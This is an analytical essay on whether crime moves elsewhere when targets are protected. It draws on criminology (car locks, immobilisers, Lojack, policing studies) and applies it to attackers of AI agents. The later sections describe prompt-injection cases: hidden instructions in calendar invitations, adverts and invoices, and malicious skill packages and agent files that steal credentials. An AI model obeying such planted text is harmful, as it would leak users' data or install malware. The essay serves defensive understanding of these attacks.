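The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* explains that displacement depends on offenders' motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives, and how many alternatives exist. People who steal for money or drugs are more likely to look for another way to get them. A casual shoplifter will probably not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck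 and gave up for the day.

Crime can also fall among targets that a measure did not cover. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in 1994. They suggested that offenders may not know how far a measure extends, and so avoid places where it does not apply, or may decide that the remaining targets are not worth the effort. The benefit can spread to other offences as well as other places. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting.

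### How often evaluators have seen it

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. They could look for displacement in more than one way in most of these evaluations, which gave 574 observations. They saw signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and of diffusion in 27 per cent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down all but two of the observations by form of displacement.

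| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place, which makes up nearly half of the observations. Across the other four forms, displacement appeared in 28 per cent of observations and diffusion in 17 per cent. The finding that the two were about equally common overall is therefore less reassuring for agents than for streets. A web page has no surrounding neighbourhood, so someone who plants text on it would be more likely to switch targets or methods.

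The rates for the less common forms are uncertain. With only 31 observations, the true rate of displacement in time could plausibly be from about 20 to 50 per cent. Evaluators may also have looked for these forms mainly when they already suspected them, which would raise the measured rates.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred, and a few gave no data to support their findings. The Center advises treating the percentages as a general guide.

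CREST reports a much higher figure, with signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55 per cent). The difference is probably partly because CREST counts studies instead of observations. Guerette and Bowers made between five and six observations per evaluation on average, so an evaluation could show displacement in one respect and none in the others. CREST also found signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome. But fewer than half as many studies measured diffusion as measured displacement, and researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they find it.

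### Measuring how much crime moves

A measure can displace some crime and still be worthwhile. To compare the crime that moves with the crime that a measure prevents, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson developed the weighted displacement quotient in 2003. It uses counts of crime before and after the measure in three areas: the treated area (A), a surrounding buffer zone (B) where displaced crime would be likely to appear, and a control area (C) that the measure should not affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the quotient is

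(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the ratio of buffer-zone crime to control-area crime, and the denominator is the change in the same ratio for the treated area. Dividing by control-area crime accounts for citywide trends.

Suppose that crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rise from 100 to 110 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 1,000. As a ratio to the control area's crimes, the buffer zone's crimes rise by 0.01 and the treated area's fall by 0.04. The quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.04, or −0.25, which means that displacement offset a quarter of the reduction. The measure prevented 40 crimes in the treated area and 30 overall.

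When crime has fallen in the treated area relative to the control area, the quotient has a simple interpretation:

| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | The buffer zone benefited too |
| 0 | No sign of displacement or diffusion |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled all of it |
| Below −1 | The measure left the two areas worse off overall |

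The result depends heavily on the control area. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, an evaluator would have expected crime to fall to 90 in both the treated area and the buffer zone without the measure. The measure would then have prevented 30 crimes in the treated area and added 20 in the buffer zone, for a quotient of −0.67. An evaluator who picked a poor control area could easily mistake minor displacement for major displacement, or the reverse.

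The increase in the buffer zone might also be due to chance rather than displacement, because an area that averages 100 crimes will often record ten more or ten fewer. The quotient is a single number and does not measure this uncertainty.

Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had the data Guerette and Bowers needed to compare spatial displacement with the overall effect. In those 13, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime, so the measures were still beneficial. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that situational prevention merely moves crime, but it comes from few studies and covers only movement between places.

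### Reviews of policing

Police can also reduce opportunities by concentrating on the places with the most crime. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 evaluations of such efforts that had also measured crime nearby. Sixteen had enough data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. It did not change significantly in the surrounding areas, though both the meta-analysis and the weighted displacement quotients leaned towards diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls nearby too.

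*Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports an average effect in the treated areas as an odds ratio of 1.39, or about 28 per cent less crime than if these areas had followed the control areas' trend. Five of the 16 studies were randomised trials.

In 2014, Cody Telep and colleagues reviewed studies of whether crime moves when police and other authorities act across larger areas, such as neighbourhoods or whole cities. Abt and colleagues report that 20 of the studies had usable data and none were randomised. The average odds ratio for the surrounding areas was 1.069 in the test for displacement and 1.111 in the most favourable test for diffusion. Figures above 1 mean that crime fell relative to the control areas, but neither result was statistically significant. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a similar result from the New Deal for Communities,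 a British regeneration programme. Evaluators found diffusion in 23 per cent of 383 buffer zones, displacement in 2 per cent, and neither in the rest.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024), covers 56 studies of policing aimed at problems such as public drinking and run-down buildings, including 30 tests for displacement and diffusion. Fourteen tests found only diffusion, three found only displacement, three found a mixture, and ten found neither. Braga could combine 22 of the tests, which on average showed diffusion, with a log ratio of 0.216 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.117 to 0.314). Crime near the treated places was therefore about 19 per cent lower than the trend near control places would predict. Braga reports this gap as 24.1 per cent, measuring it as a share of the actual crime level instead of the predicted one.

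This apparent benefit is almost as large as the effect on the treated places, where the average log ratio was 0.233. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of tests, but it would be surprising if police had nearly the same effect on streets they were not targeting. About four-fifths of the tests in the review were not randomised, so some treated places and their surroundings may have been improving together for other reasons.

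Abt and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Some of the reviews include the same studies, so together they provide less evidence than 17 independent reviews would. Street lighting and place managers, such as parking attendants and bus drivers, are closer to Clarke's programme. Of the 15 street lighting studies that tested for displacement, five reported some. Three studies of place managers tested for it and found no significant displacement.

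### Where displaced crime could hide

Evaluators usually look for displaced crime in the streets around a treated area. This is sensible because offenders prefer areas they know, but it misses offenders who move to another part of the city. Crime can also move outside the area covered by the police force that supplies the data. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* quotes a police officer who expects this and adds that "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care."

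Displacement is harder to trace when offenders switch to a different type of crime. If a street robber takes up internet fraud, an evaluator who counts only robberies will record a success and no displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that the published figures for displacement may be too low because some offenders switch to crimes that are difficult to detect or that victims seldom report. A change of method within the same crime affects the results less. After one scheme restricted access to the backs of houses, burglars used front entrances more, but the total number of burglaries still fell substantially. This change took some time to appear, so a short study could have missed it.

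Small studies can miss displacement even when they measure crime in the right places. Santiago Tobón, an economist who worked on a large policing experiment in Bogotá, gave an example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. In his example, a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and police eliminate crime in half of them. If all of those crimes move to neighbouring streets, and each hot spot has 20 such streets, each street gains only half a crime. The police would easily detect the fall of ten crimes in each hot spot, but the rise of half a crime per street could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Evaluators might then report a large benefit and no significant displacement, although the policy had prevented no crime.

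These weaknesses can conceal diffusion as well as displacement, so they do not show that the reviews are wrong, but they make a finding of "no significant displacement" less informative than it sounds. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, for instance, summarises tests in which only one study reported a statistically significant displacement effect, but displacement would have to be large to reach significance in a small study. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) notes that the median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each treatment group.

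### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman, Tobón and colleagues designed their experiment to detect small effects that other studies could miss. In 2016 the city of Bogotá agreed to assign 1,919 street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) at random to extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. On 756 segments, police increased their patrols from about 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The city assigned 201 segments to services such as clearing rubbish and repairing lights, and 75 of these also received the extra patrols. The researchers could follow reported crime on all the city's 136,984 segments, and looked for displacement within 250 metres of the treated ones.

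Reported crime on the treated segments fell by 13 per cent with extra patrols and 18 per cent with better services, but neither result was statistically significant. Together, the two measures prevented an estimated 101 crimes there. Nearby segments had slightly more crime than expected. The increase near patrolled segments was only about 0.017 crimes per segment, but it adds up to 872 crimes across the 52,095 segments close enough to count. The smaller increase near segments that received better services brings the total to 914.

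The table shows the estimated net effect on the city over the eight months, counting both the treated segments and those nearby.

| Type of crime | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

The best estimate is thus that crime rose by about 2 per cent, but every interval in the table includes zero. In the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the experiment can rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 per cent. This is a disappointing result for a policy that nearly doubled patrols on the chosen streets.

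Evidence that crime moved is weaker. The increase around the extra patrols had a p-value of 0.112, so a result at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if patrols had no effect nearby. Displacement alone also does not easily explain the estimates, because crime fell by an estimated 101 on the patrolled streets but rose by 914 nearby. Offenders who moved may have committed more crimes than before, but more likely chance exaggerated the increase, hid part of the direct benefit, or both. When the researchers counted how many treated segments were nearby, instead of whether there were any, the estimated effect of patrols on neighbouring streets changed from a small increase to a small decrease.

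The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is somewhat stronger, with a p-value of 0.071 in the main analysis. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will still want it on the next street, whereas someone who avoids a fight in the heat of the moment may have no reason to start one later. They cite other cases in which people with a lasting motive worked around enforcement. Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities, and drunk drivers in India took routes without checkpoints.

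The Bogotá results do not overturn the reviews. The average diffusion effect in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly American studies is within the range compatible with the Bogotá data, though at its edge. Braga includes an early report of the experiment among the 56 studies and still finds diffusion on average. But the experiment was larger than most of those studies and used random assignment, so it deserves more weight than it would get in a simple count of studies. It tested only patrols and city services, which left the valuables on neighbouring streets as easy to steal as before.

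Tobón expects little displacement where most crimes have no lasting or financial motive. Where most do, he thinks targeted measures work better if the profits are concentrated in a few places and cannot move, or if a greater chance of arrest deters many offenders. Fraud against agents has a financial motive and rarely leads to arrest, so whether a fraudster moves on after meeting a well-defended agent depends largely on how easily they can find another agent worth attacking.

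## When one target is protected and its neighbour is not

Well-defended and poorly defended AI agents can read the same web page, whereas Bogotá's extra patrols covered whole streets. Car security is a closer parallel, because governments and manufacturers have several times protected some cars but left similar ones parked beside them without protection. Police and insurers usually record the model and age of a stolen car, so researchers can check which cars thieves took instead.

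### Steering locks on some cars or on all

A steering column lock keeps a thief from steering a car without its key. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and on nearly all those already on the road by the end of June 1962. Manufacturers chose the steering lock. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to fit the locks only to new cars, starting with new models in 1970. Webb (1994) compares the results in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*.

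When new British cars had steering column locks, thieves turned to older cars without them. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, found that in a sample from London's Metropolitan Police District, new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen vehicles in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, while the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled. Only 37 per cent of London's cars had the locks in 1973, so a thief who came across a car with one could usually find an easier car nearby.

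We cannot tell from the British figures whether the locks reduced car theft overall or only moved it to older cars. Vehicle thefts across the country were 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969, but car theft had been rising since the 1960s, before the locks arrived. If thefts would have risen by 42 per cent anyway, thieves stole an old car for every new one they passed over. If thefts would have risen by more than that, the locks prevented some of them.

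The researchers expected more benefit once most cars had locks, which they predicted would happen in London by 1980. Over the following decade, thefts of vehicles in England and Wales rose by only about a fifth relative to the number of vehicles on the road, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Some thieves may have switched from taking cars to taking what was in them, but Webb points out that victims were also reporting more of these thefts and that more cars had stereos worth stealing.

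An early report credited the German rule with a 63 per cent fall in car thefts between 1960 and 1963. Webb explains that this was a mistake, because only the 1960 figure included motorcycles. With motorcycles counted in both years, thefts fell by 20 per cent. German police began counting car thefts separately in 1963, and thefts per registered car kept falling through the 1970s.

Germany had some displacement too, but mostly to mopeds and motorcycles, which accounted for 70 per cent of its vehicle thefts by 1980. The slowest mopeds were exempt from the rule. The locks may also have worked badly on motorcycles, because a thief gets more leverage from handlebars than from a steering wheel and can lift the front wheel and push the machine away. After Germany introduced a helmet law, motorcycle theft fell sharply, presumably because a thief without a helmet was now conspicuous. Car theft did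 not rise in response. By then, Germany's cars had been hard to steal for almost 20 years, and Webb suggests that young people had lost the habit of stealing them.

The American evidence is weaker. In 1974, cars with steering locks made up about 58 per cent of those on the road but 45 per cent of those stolen, so thieves were roughly 40 per cent less likely to take a car that had a lock. However, nobody had collected comparable figures from before the locks were introduced, and older cars are often easier targets for other reasons. Their owners tend to be poorer and more likely to park on the street in high-crime areas.

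### Immobilisers and the cars without them

An electronic immobiliser prevents thieves from hot-wiring a car. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (*The Engine Immobilizer*, 2013) treated this as a natural experiment, because a car's protection now depended on when it was built rather than on how worried its owner was about theft. They studied 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008.

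Each year, thieves took an average of 3.9 in every 1,000 cars without a standard immobiliser and 1.9 in every 1,000 cars with one. After adjusting for the cars' age and model, the researchers estimated that the device reduced theft by 72 per cent. But part of the difference between protected and unprotected cars arose because thieves turned to the unprotected ones. Thefts of those rose by an estimated 26 per cent once protected cars were on the market. Allowing for this lowered the estimated reduction to 46 per cent.

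These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls. In ordinary percentages, the 72 becomes 51 and the 46 becomes 37. The estimate of displacement is also imprecise, compatible with anything from almost no increase to one of about two-thirds. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40 per cent.

Even with this displacement, the rule was good value. Manufacturers had to fit 34 cars with the €50 device to prevent one theft, for a total of €1,700. A British estimate of the social cost of a stolen vehicle was about €6,600.

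The effect of immobilisers on total car theft depends on how many cars have them. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report summarised by Russell Webster, compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. At first they had little effect on car crime, because thieves switched to older cars, but theft fell steeply once most cars had them. A country that stopped halfway through the rollout might therefore wrongly conclude that immobilisers did not work.

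Some thieves also changed their methods, stealing keys from homes, changing rooms and car showrooms. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics. Even so, later cars with immobilisers remained about as well protected as the first ones. These methods required more preparation or technical knowledge than hot-wiring, and apparently only a minority of thieves used them.

### Visible and hidden precautions

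Thieves can avoid a protected target only if they can tell that it is protected. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compares iron bars on a window, which a burglar sees from the street, with a safe, which he discovers only after breaking in.

Suppose a household spends x on precautions, a burglar who gets in takes s(x), and the chance of a burglar getting in is p. The household wants to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

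p × s(x) + x

Spending more on a precaution reduces s(x), whether or not anyone can see the precaution. A household that buys a safe does not change its own p, because burglars choose houses without knowing which ones contain safes. Bars lower p by sending the burglar to another house. If every household buys bars or safes, burglars have no easier house to go to, but p still falls because burglary pays less and burglars put less effort into it.

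| Who decides | Benefits they take into account |
|---|---|
| One household buying a hidden precaution | Burglars who get in take less |
| One household buying a visible precaution | Burglars who get in take less, and some go elsewhere |
| All households together | Burglars who get in take less, and there are fewer burglaries |
| Society, including burglars | There are fewer burglaries |

Society's list is shorter because Shavell counts stolen goods as a transfer from one person to another. The social costs in his model are the money households spend on precautions and the effort burglars spend on stealing. Readers who don't want to count a burglar's gains as a benefit can use the row for all households together.

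Some invented figures show how private choices go wrong. Suppose window bars cost $50 and spare a household an expected loss of $100 because a burglar goes next door instead. The household gains $50, but its neighbours lose $100, so the street is $50 worse off. Now suppose a safe also costs $50, saves the household only $20, and saves other households $100 between them by making burglary less profitable. The household won't buy it, although the street would gain $70.

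Households acting alone therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than would be best for all of them. They may buy too many or too few visible ones, such as bars, depending on whether these do more to divert burglars to other homes or to discourage them from burglary. *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, by van Ypersele and Hotte, presents a later model in which visible protection always harms other people.

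Hidden precautions discourage burglars in general only if burglars know that some houses have them. Shavell assumes that they learn this from long experience.

### The same tracking device in two countries

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car if it is stolen. It has been sold in both of the ways Shavell describes. In the United States, any owner could buy one, and no sticker showed which cars had it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, who found that every three devices in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably.

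Lojack could have such a large effect because it endangered a thief's whole business. Police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had it, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles, the signals led them to 53 workshops that took stolen cars apart. A thief who could not tell which cars had the device had to treat every car as a risk.

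Lojack buyers and their insurers received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. Most of the rest went to other car owners, who had paid nothing. Far fewer people bought the device than would have been best for everyone, as Shavell's theory predicts.

Ford had exclusive use of Lojack in Mexico for several years. It installed the device in certain new models in four states and advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after the programme began.

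| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent. The 22 additional thefts of the same models elsewhere offset 18 per cent of that reduction. That much displacement is often tolerable, but people in the other states bore all of it and had no say in the programme.

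The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 18 per cent covers only the same models, and the estimates for other models are so uncertain that they are consistent with either a large general benefit or enough displacement to cancel the entire gain. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those that Lojack prevented.

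Mexican thieves knew which models had Lojack, but not which owners were still paying for it. The service was free for the first year, and only 60 per cent of owners then renewed it. Thefts were 51 per cent lower in a car's first year and 44 per cent lower in its second. Owners who let the service lapse apparently kept much of its protection, because thieves could not tell which cars were still covered.

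The two countries differed in their police and in their markets for stolen cars, so visibility may not explain the whole contrast. But thieves in each country responded as the theory predicts.

### Bank cards and online services

Chip and PIN makes a stolen or copied bank card difficult to use in a shop, but it does not protect purchases that need only the card number. Britain adopted it in the mid-2000s. According to APACS, then the trade body for British payments, fraud losses in the country's shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008. Losses on purchases by internet, phone and post rose from £151 million to £328 million. Losses on British cards abroad, where many shops still relied on the magnetic stripe, also more than doubled. Online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, but criminals with stolen card details could also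 use them remotely or abroad instead of in British shops.

Customers can also switch between criminal businesses. Booter services, for example, charge a fee to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that closing individual services reduced attacks only briefly. But an FBI operation against several of them in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

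Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. The new sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most, evidently because customers had found other services by then. A second wave of seizures made little difference.

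Police have sometimes planned for this kind of displacement. When police closed the large online drug market AlphaBay in July 2017, Dutch police were already secretly running a rival called Hansa. Many AlphaBay users moved there, and the police collected information about them before closing Hansa too.

### When people did not switch

The best-known case of people not switching to an alternative concerns suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, studied what happened when Britain removed carbon monoxide from its household gas supply. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. By 1975 gas suicides had almost disappeared, and total suicides had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe.

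Other methods remained available, but few people appear to have turned to them. Clarke and Mayhew argue that people did not see the alternatives as equivalent, because they needed more preparation or were more frightening. Many suicidal crises also pass, so a person who survives one may never try again. The new gas supply eventually reached every home, so nobody could find the old kind next door.

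A fraudster's wish for money does not pass in the same way, and he may see two victims as interchangeable. The gas case therefore disproves the idea that a determined person will always find another way, but it is weak evidence of how often a thief will move to another target.

### Conditions that favour displacement

When only some targets are protected, offenders can switch to the others, but they do not always do so. Since 1999, the Netherlands has required new homes to have burglary-resistant doors and windows. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that burglary in new homes fell from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent a year. Burglars also seemed to avoid older, less protected homes right beside the new ones, though the evidence on whether burglary rose in older homes overall was ambiguous. Burglars may have given up on the whole neighbourhood, whereas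 a car thief can easily try the next car in the row.

Visible protection encourages displacement, and offenders can sometimes infer protection that they cannot see. An immobiliser is invisible from the pavement, but Dutch number plates are issued in sequence, so they reveal a car's age. A thief could also learn that the Peugeot 205 never had an immobiliser as standard and that its successor, the 206, did. The last cars built without immobilisers had lower theft rates than older ones, possibly because they looked like protected cars.

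Owners often have a reason to make hidden protection visible. Shavell gives the example of a sticker on a car window that names the alarm inside. The sticker benefits its owner by sending thieves to other cars. But if people without alarms can get the same sticker, they will use it too, and thieves will learn to ignore it.

Displacement is also more likely when a close substitute is available. In Mexico, thefts rose most clearly for the same models that had become risky to steal elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts, since a workshop that needs Ford Windstar parts cannot use parts from another make. He found no sign that thieves in the four states switched to similar vehicles, such as other minivans. An evaluator who looked only at similar cars nearby would have missed the displacement.

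Being able to find another victim easily has a similar effect. In Mexican states within about 320 kilometres of the protected ones, thefts of the Lojack models rose by 156 per cent, while the increases further away were smaller and could have been due to chance. In *Private Security*, Hui-Wen and Png (1994) use a theoretical model to show that visible security is more likely to divert criminals than to deter them when other victims are easy to find or the property is valuable. In their model, extra security by one potential victim also leads others to spend more. *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*, by Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele, describes how this kind of competition between households in rich neighbourhoods can drive criminals towards poorer ones.

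Professional offenders are also more likely than casual ones to gain enough from learning a way round a measure to justify the effort. After steering locks became common in Britain, police and owners recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars. This suggests that joyriders, who abandon cars, were giving up faster than thieves who sell them, although insurance fraud may account for some of the unrecovered cars.

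The Dutch results also varied with the price of the car. Converted to ordinary percentages, the estimated reduction in theft from immobilisers was about 50 per cent for the two cheapest classes of car, a little under 30 per cent for compact and mid-size cars, and 15 per cent for executive cars. The last figure could easily be due to chance. Some expensive cars probably had immobilisers before they became standard, which would make the measured effect too small. But van Ours and Vollaard cite police investigators who thought the device mainly stopped people looking for a joyride or a lift home after a night out. Thieves who stole cars to sell were already the greater threat to expensive models, and the immobiliser discouraged them less.

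## Are attackers moving to less defended agent workflows?

A fraudster whose planted text stops working on one agent can improve the text, put it somewhere else, look for a weaker agent or give up. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who treat agents as the offenders, call displacement the "standard corollary" of situational prevention. To demonstrate displacement, researchers would have to observe attackers before and after a defence was introduced and show that the defence changed what they did. Nobody appears to have done this for agents. There is evidence that attacks have changed, but explanations of why are mostly guesswork.

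The table therefore grades whether a change has happened separately from whether a defence caused it. "Observed" means that someone has documented it, "suggested" means that the evidence points that way but has other explanations, and "only possible" means that attackers could do it but nobody has shown that they have.

| Form | Change | Has it happened? | Did a defence cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
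| Method | Successful planted text reads more like social engineering | Observed | Suggested |
| Channel | Attackers use skill files | Observed | Only possible |
| Channel | Attackers use calendar invitations and adverts | Suggested | Only possible |
| Target | Attackers go after coding agents and skill marketplaces | Observed | Only possible |
| Time | Attackers publish a harmless skill and add malicious code later | Observed | Suggested |
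| Type of crime | Attackers give up on agents and deceive people instead | Only possible | Only possible |

### Better lies or different victims

The best evidence that attackers changed course after a defence improved is their shift from direct instructions to social engineering. OpenAI says attacks "responded" this way once models became harder to fool with direct instructions, such as ones added to a Wikipedia article.

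The shift could also have occurred without attackers changing anything, because OpenAI was describing the most effective attacks. Suppose attackers send 900 blunt commands and 100 plausible lies, and each kind works one time in ten. The successes are 90 commands and 10 lies. If training then stops all but one of those 90 commands, 10 of the 11 remaining successes are lies. OpenAI's example email also came from researchers rather than criminals, and most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web was still blunt. Some attackers have probably adapted, but the shift in what works may exaggerate how many.

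Adapting to a defence is also different from leaving for a weaker agent. An attacker who rewrites an email to get past ChatGPT is still attacking ChatGPT, and users of weaker agents are no worse off unless the improved email reaches them too. If attackers adapt, attempts on the defended agent stay up and the defence gradually becomes less effective, whereas if they leave, those attempts fall and other people's losses rise. OpenAI reports that attackers mostly try to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. But without a count of attempts over time, outsiders cannot tell whether attackers are adapting or leaving.

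### New places to put the text

Khodayari and colleagues found some planted text in the headers that a server sends before a web page. Normally, only someone who controls the server can put text there, so site owners presumably wrote it for crawlers. There is no sign that they had moved from a better-guarded channel.

Calendar invitations look more like criminal innovation. One tool that Proofpoint found on sale disguises planted text as a meeting agenda. The text is an instruction for the agent to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction. But criminals were already sending invitations to people. Users of the Tycoon phishing service, for example, sent invitations with links to pages that stole passwords. Planted text doesn't need a person to click, only an agent that summarises invitations. The sellers seem to have adapted a familiar trick for use against agents, and they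 could have done so without any defence forcing them to change.

Proofpoint also found criminals planning to hide instructions in adverts, such as in the text description of an image. Adverts appear on sites the attacker doesn't control, so a shop that moderates its kettle reviews carefully could still show planted text to the woman's agent through an advert.

Phishing emails that target both people and their assistants add to ordinary phishing, since the sender gives up nothing by targeting the assistant too. Mascellino describes another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, and an employee would still have had to make the change.

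Attackers can have more success against the same agent by changing where they plant instructions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, gave agents long tasks that involved reading many kinds of material, and planted the same instructions in different places. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions in a project's README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as those in a code or data file. This is understandable, since people write README files to be followed. The pattern varied between agents, however, and even advanced models could not reliably pick the best place for an attack. Attackers would have to experiment, and they would learn little from failures, because agents mostly ignored the instructions that failed instead of openly rejecting them.

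### Coding agents and skill marketplaces

Criminals have attacked agents on a large scale through skills, the add-on packages that users install for their agents. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. In its first audit, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. The attackers gave their skills names that imitated popular ones and inflated their own download counts. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

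New adoption explains the campaign better than displacement does. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to 66,157 by 20 April, and attackers could publish a malicious skill for free, spending only the time to prepare it. They would have had a reason to target ClawHub even if every browser agent had remained easy to fool. The timing does not rule out displacement, however, because OpenAI had announced its hardening of the Atlas browser agent only weeks before the campaign.

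*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most were familiar software supply-chain attacks, in which criminals slip malicious code into packages that programmers download. A few large campaigns accounted for most of them. If these attackers switched from another kind of attack, it was probably poisoning software packages rather than planting text for browser agents.

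Google's threat researchers also link the risk to the rapid spread of coding assistants and to programmers checking outside code less carefully as they work faster. Coker (2026) summarises their September report in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. One criminal group, UNC6780, hides malicious files in the folders that coding assistants use, then collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. It has also continued to compromise ordinary software packages, so coding assistants look like an extra target for the group rather than a replacement.

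A smaller incident more closely resembles the hostile kettle review. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Security engineer Marc David (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. Nobody knows what the file's author had attacked before, so the case cannot count as displacement.

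Some attackers on ClawHub did behave as if they expected obstacles. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers republishing the same malicious skill under new names or new authors. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, which would defeat a marketplace check made only at publication. Both tactics would also help an attacker who had met no resistance, because republishing multiplies copies and waiting gives a skill time to attract users. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads, but download counts were inflated in the earlier campaign, so the number of victims may be lower.

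*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub in April. By 15 July, only 23 of them remained identifiable in the registry, and everything from the two most prolific publishers had gone. Those publishers may have given up, returned under other names or moved to another marketplace. Tracking them would reveal more about possible displacement than counting the skills.

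### The gap between browsers and skill files

Attackers in 2026 had some reason to target agents through skill files rather than the browser. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) note in *False Floors* that none of 140 handcrafted browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Attacks through skill files succeeded in 50.5 per cent of runs without added defences, with rates from 26 to 94 per cent across five models. Both datasets come from Saban (2026), *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, so the contrast depends on a single source.

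The two tests differ in several ways besides the channel.

| | Browser test | Skill-file test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two | Five |
| Attacker's goal | Eight kinds, including halting the task and stealing data | Stealing data only |
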